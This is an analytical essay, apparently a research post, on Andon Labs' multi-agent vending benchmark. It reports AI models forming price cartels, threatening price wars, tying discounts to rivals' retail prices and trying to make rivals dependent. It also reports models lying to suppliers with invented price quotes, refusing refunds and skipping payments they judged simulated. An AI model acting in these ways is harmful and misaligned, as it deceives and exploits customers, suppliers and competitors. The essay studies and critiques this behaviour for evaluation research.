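In July, Andon Labs matched Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a second-hand account in TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing. Another second-hand account, Pogled.info's Bulgarian commentary *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*, adds that it set minimum prices and threatened a price war when competitors refused.

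Such an offer doesn't have to make anyone dependent. Suppose a competitor buys cola at $1.00 a can and sells 20 cans a day at $1.80, for a daily profit of $16. Opus 5 offers to supply cans at 85 cents if the competitor charges at least $2.00. The competitor would then make at least $1.15 a can and earn more than before if it sold at least 14 a day. As long as it can return to its old supplier on the same terms, it is no more dependent than before, and Opus 5 has in effect paid it to charge more. The deal resembles Mythos Preview's only if the competitor lets its other source of supply lapse.

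Press reports disagree about who won these games. Vending Times (2026) put Opus 5 first with an average of $11,182, but the leaderboard published by Andon Labs confirms that this is its average when playing alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also attributes the figure to the competition, but correctly reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena games. Sol won while paying customers $655 in refunds over six games, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5, and while breaking two truces with competitors, compared with Opus 5's eleven.

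The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), which reports four Arena games among those three models. The earlier Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time, and never took part. All three new models lied to suppliers. The summary of their conduct also lists refusing refunds and keeping goods without paying for them, but no attempt to control a rival's supplies.

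| 2026 | Model | Use of supplies against a rival | Arena result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Made a rival dependent and threatened to cut it off | Not given by Anthropic |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Planned it in one instance | Finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Offered discounts tied to retail prices | Lost to GPT-5.6 Sol |
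| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in the summary of their conduct | GPT-6 Sol won three games of four |

### How far to trust the vending machines

The samples in the table are too small to show whether some models try to make rivals dependent and others don't. Fable 5's Arena results come from five games. If a model tried to make a rival dependent in one game out of five on average, about a third of five-game batches would contain no attempt. Andon Labs ran more simulations to study price-fixing and found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8, but there is no comparable count for dependence.

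Anthropic also regrets that it couldn't give Andon Labs the final version of Mythos Preview to test. The final version behaved somewhat better towards others in Anthropic's other tests, which mostly don't combine several agents with long tasks. Anthropic expects this would have made at least a modest difference in the Arena.

The instructions matter more than the number of games. An ordinary firm wants profit, so weakening a trading partner helps it only by getting it better terms, but an Arena agent has to beat its partner. If it cuts an equally strong partner's fallback by a dollar, it gains 50 cents if they reach a deal and nothing if they don't. The partner loses 50 cents with a deal and the whole dollar without one, so the gap between them widens by a dollar either way. The Arena therefore rewards damaging rivals even when no deal follows, and the threat of shutdown makes losing worse.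 Its results are weak evidence of how an agent told simply to run a profitable shop would behave.

The Arena also removes some of the reactions that made it worthwhile to keep a partner who had alternatives. The game ends after a year, and Vending Times reports that the models write to each other under pseudonyms. An agent that cheats its customers in one game doesn't meet wary customers in the next. Agents can complain to a simulated management, but TechRepublic reports that every complaint received the same automatic reply and led to no action.

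The models often wrote as though they knew that the business wasn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent may well do things to imaginary competitors that it wouldn't do to real ones. But Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later pursued it in the same run, so its own description of the rules was a poor guide to what it did. A model could also harm a real competitor that it mistook for a simulated one. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people tell a video game from life.

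There is also little sign that these tactics helped the models that used them. Fable 5 finished behind both of its opponents, one of which, GPT-5.5, never accepted an invitation to collude. Opus 5 lost to a model that paid far more in refunds. GPT-6 Sol won most of the September games without colluding, though it did deceive suppliers. Other factors also affect who wins, such as how well a model keeps its machines stocked, so these results don't prove that making others dependent is a bad strategy either. Andon Labs could test this by running the same games with and without wholesale trade between competitors and comparing each model's profits.

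An agent has an incentive to make others dependent on it only if doing so improves its result. A model can try to lock in a competitor because its training rewarded similar conduct, or because its training text included many descriptions of how businesses behave. Andon Labs favours the first explanation, but it tests finished models and can't observe what their developers rewarded.

### Do models respond to fallbacks?

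The strategy works between two language models only if the agent recognises that its counterpart's alternatives affect the terms of a deal, and the counterpart gives way when those alternatives get worse. The Arena provides some evidence that agents recognise this. Much more of the evidence is about a simpler tactic, in which the agent exaggerates its own alternatives.

Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and said the results were what a retired distributor had charged. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model could see the true one or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also invented price quotes, and Fable 5 had used the same tactic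 in June.

These models evidently treat a good fallback as leverage. The supplier's reply fits the outside-option principle, since the supplier matched the claimed alternative and conceded nothing more, though one reply from a simulated supplier can't establish a rule. But an invented quote changes only what the supplier believes about the model's fallback, not the supplier's own alternatives. The students in Bacharach and Lawler's pay dispute also thought first of each side's own alternatives. Language models learn from what people write, so they may share this habit.

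The evidence on the second condition is older and points the other way. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had language models bargain with one another. A model that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by 20 percent against GPT-4. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite, because someone desperate for a deal has a poor fallback and should get worse terms. An agent that bargained like GPT-4 would gain less from weakening its counterpart than the formula predicts, because it would concede part of its advantage.

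Current models may well bargain harder than GPT-4 did. PieArena tests newer ones, but a high score could come from a bold opening offer as easily as from attention to the other side's alternatives. A direct test would repeat a negotiation over $100, change only the counterpart's fallback, say from $40 to $30, and measure how far the agreement moved. Researchers could then let the agent pay either to lower that fallback or to raise its own by the same amount. They would have to tell the agent to maximise its own profit, without asking it to beat anyone.
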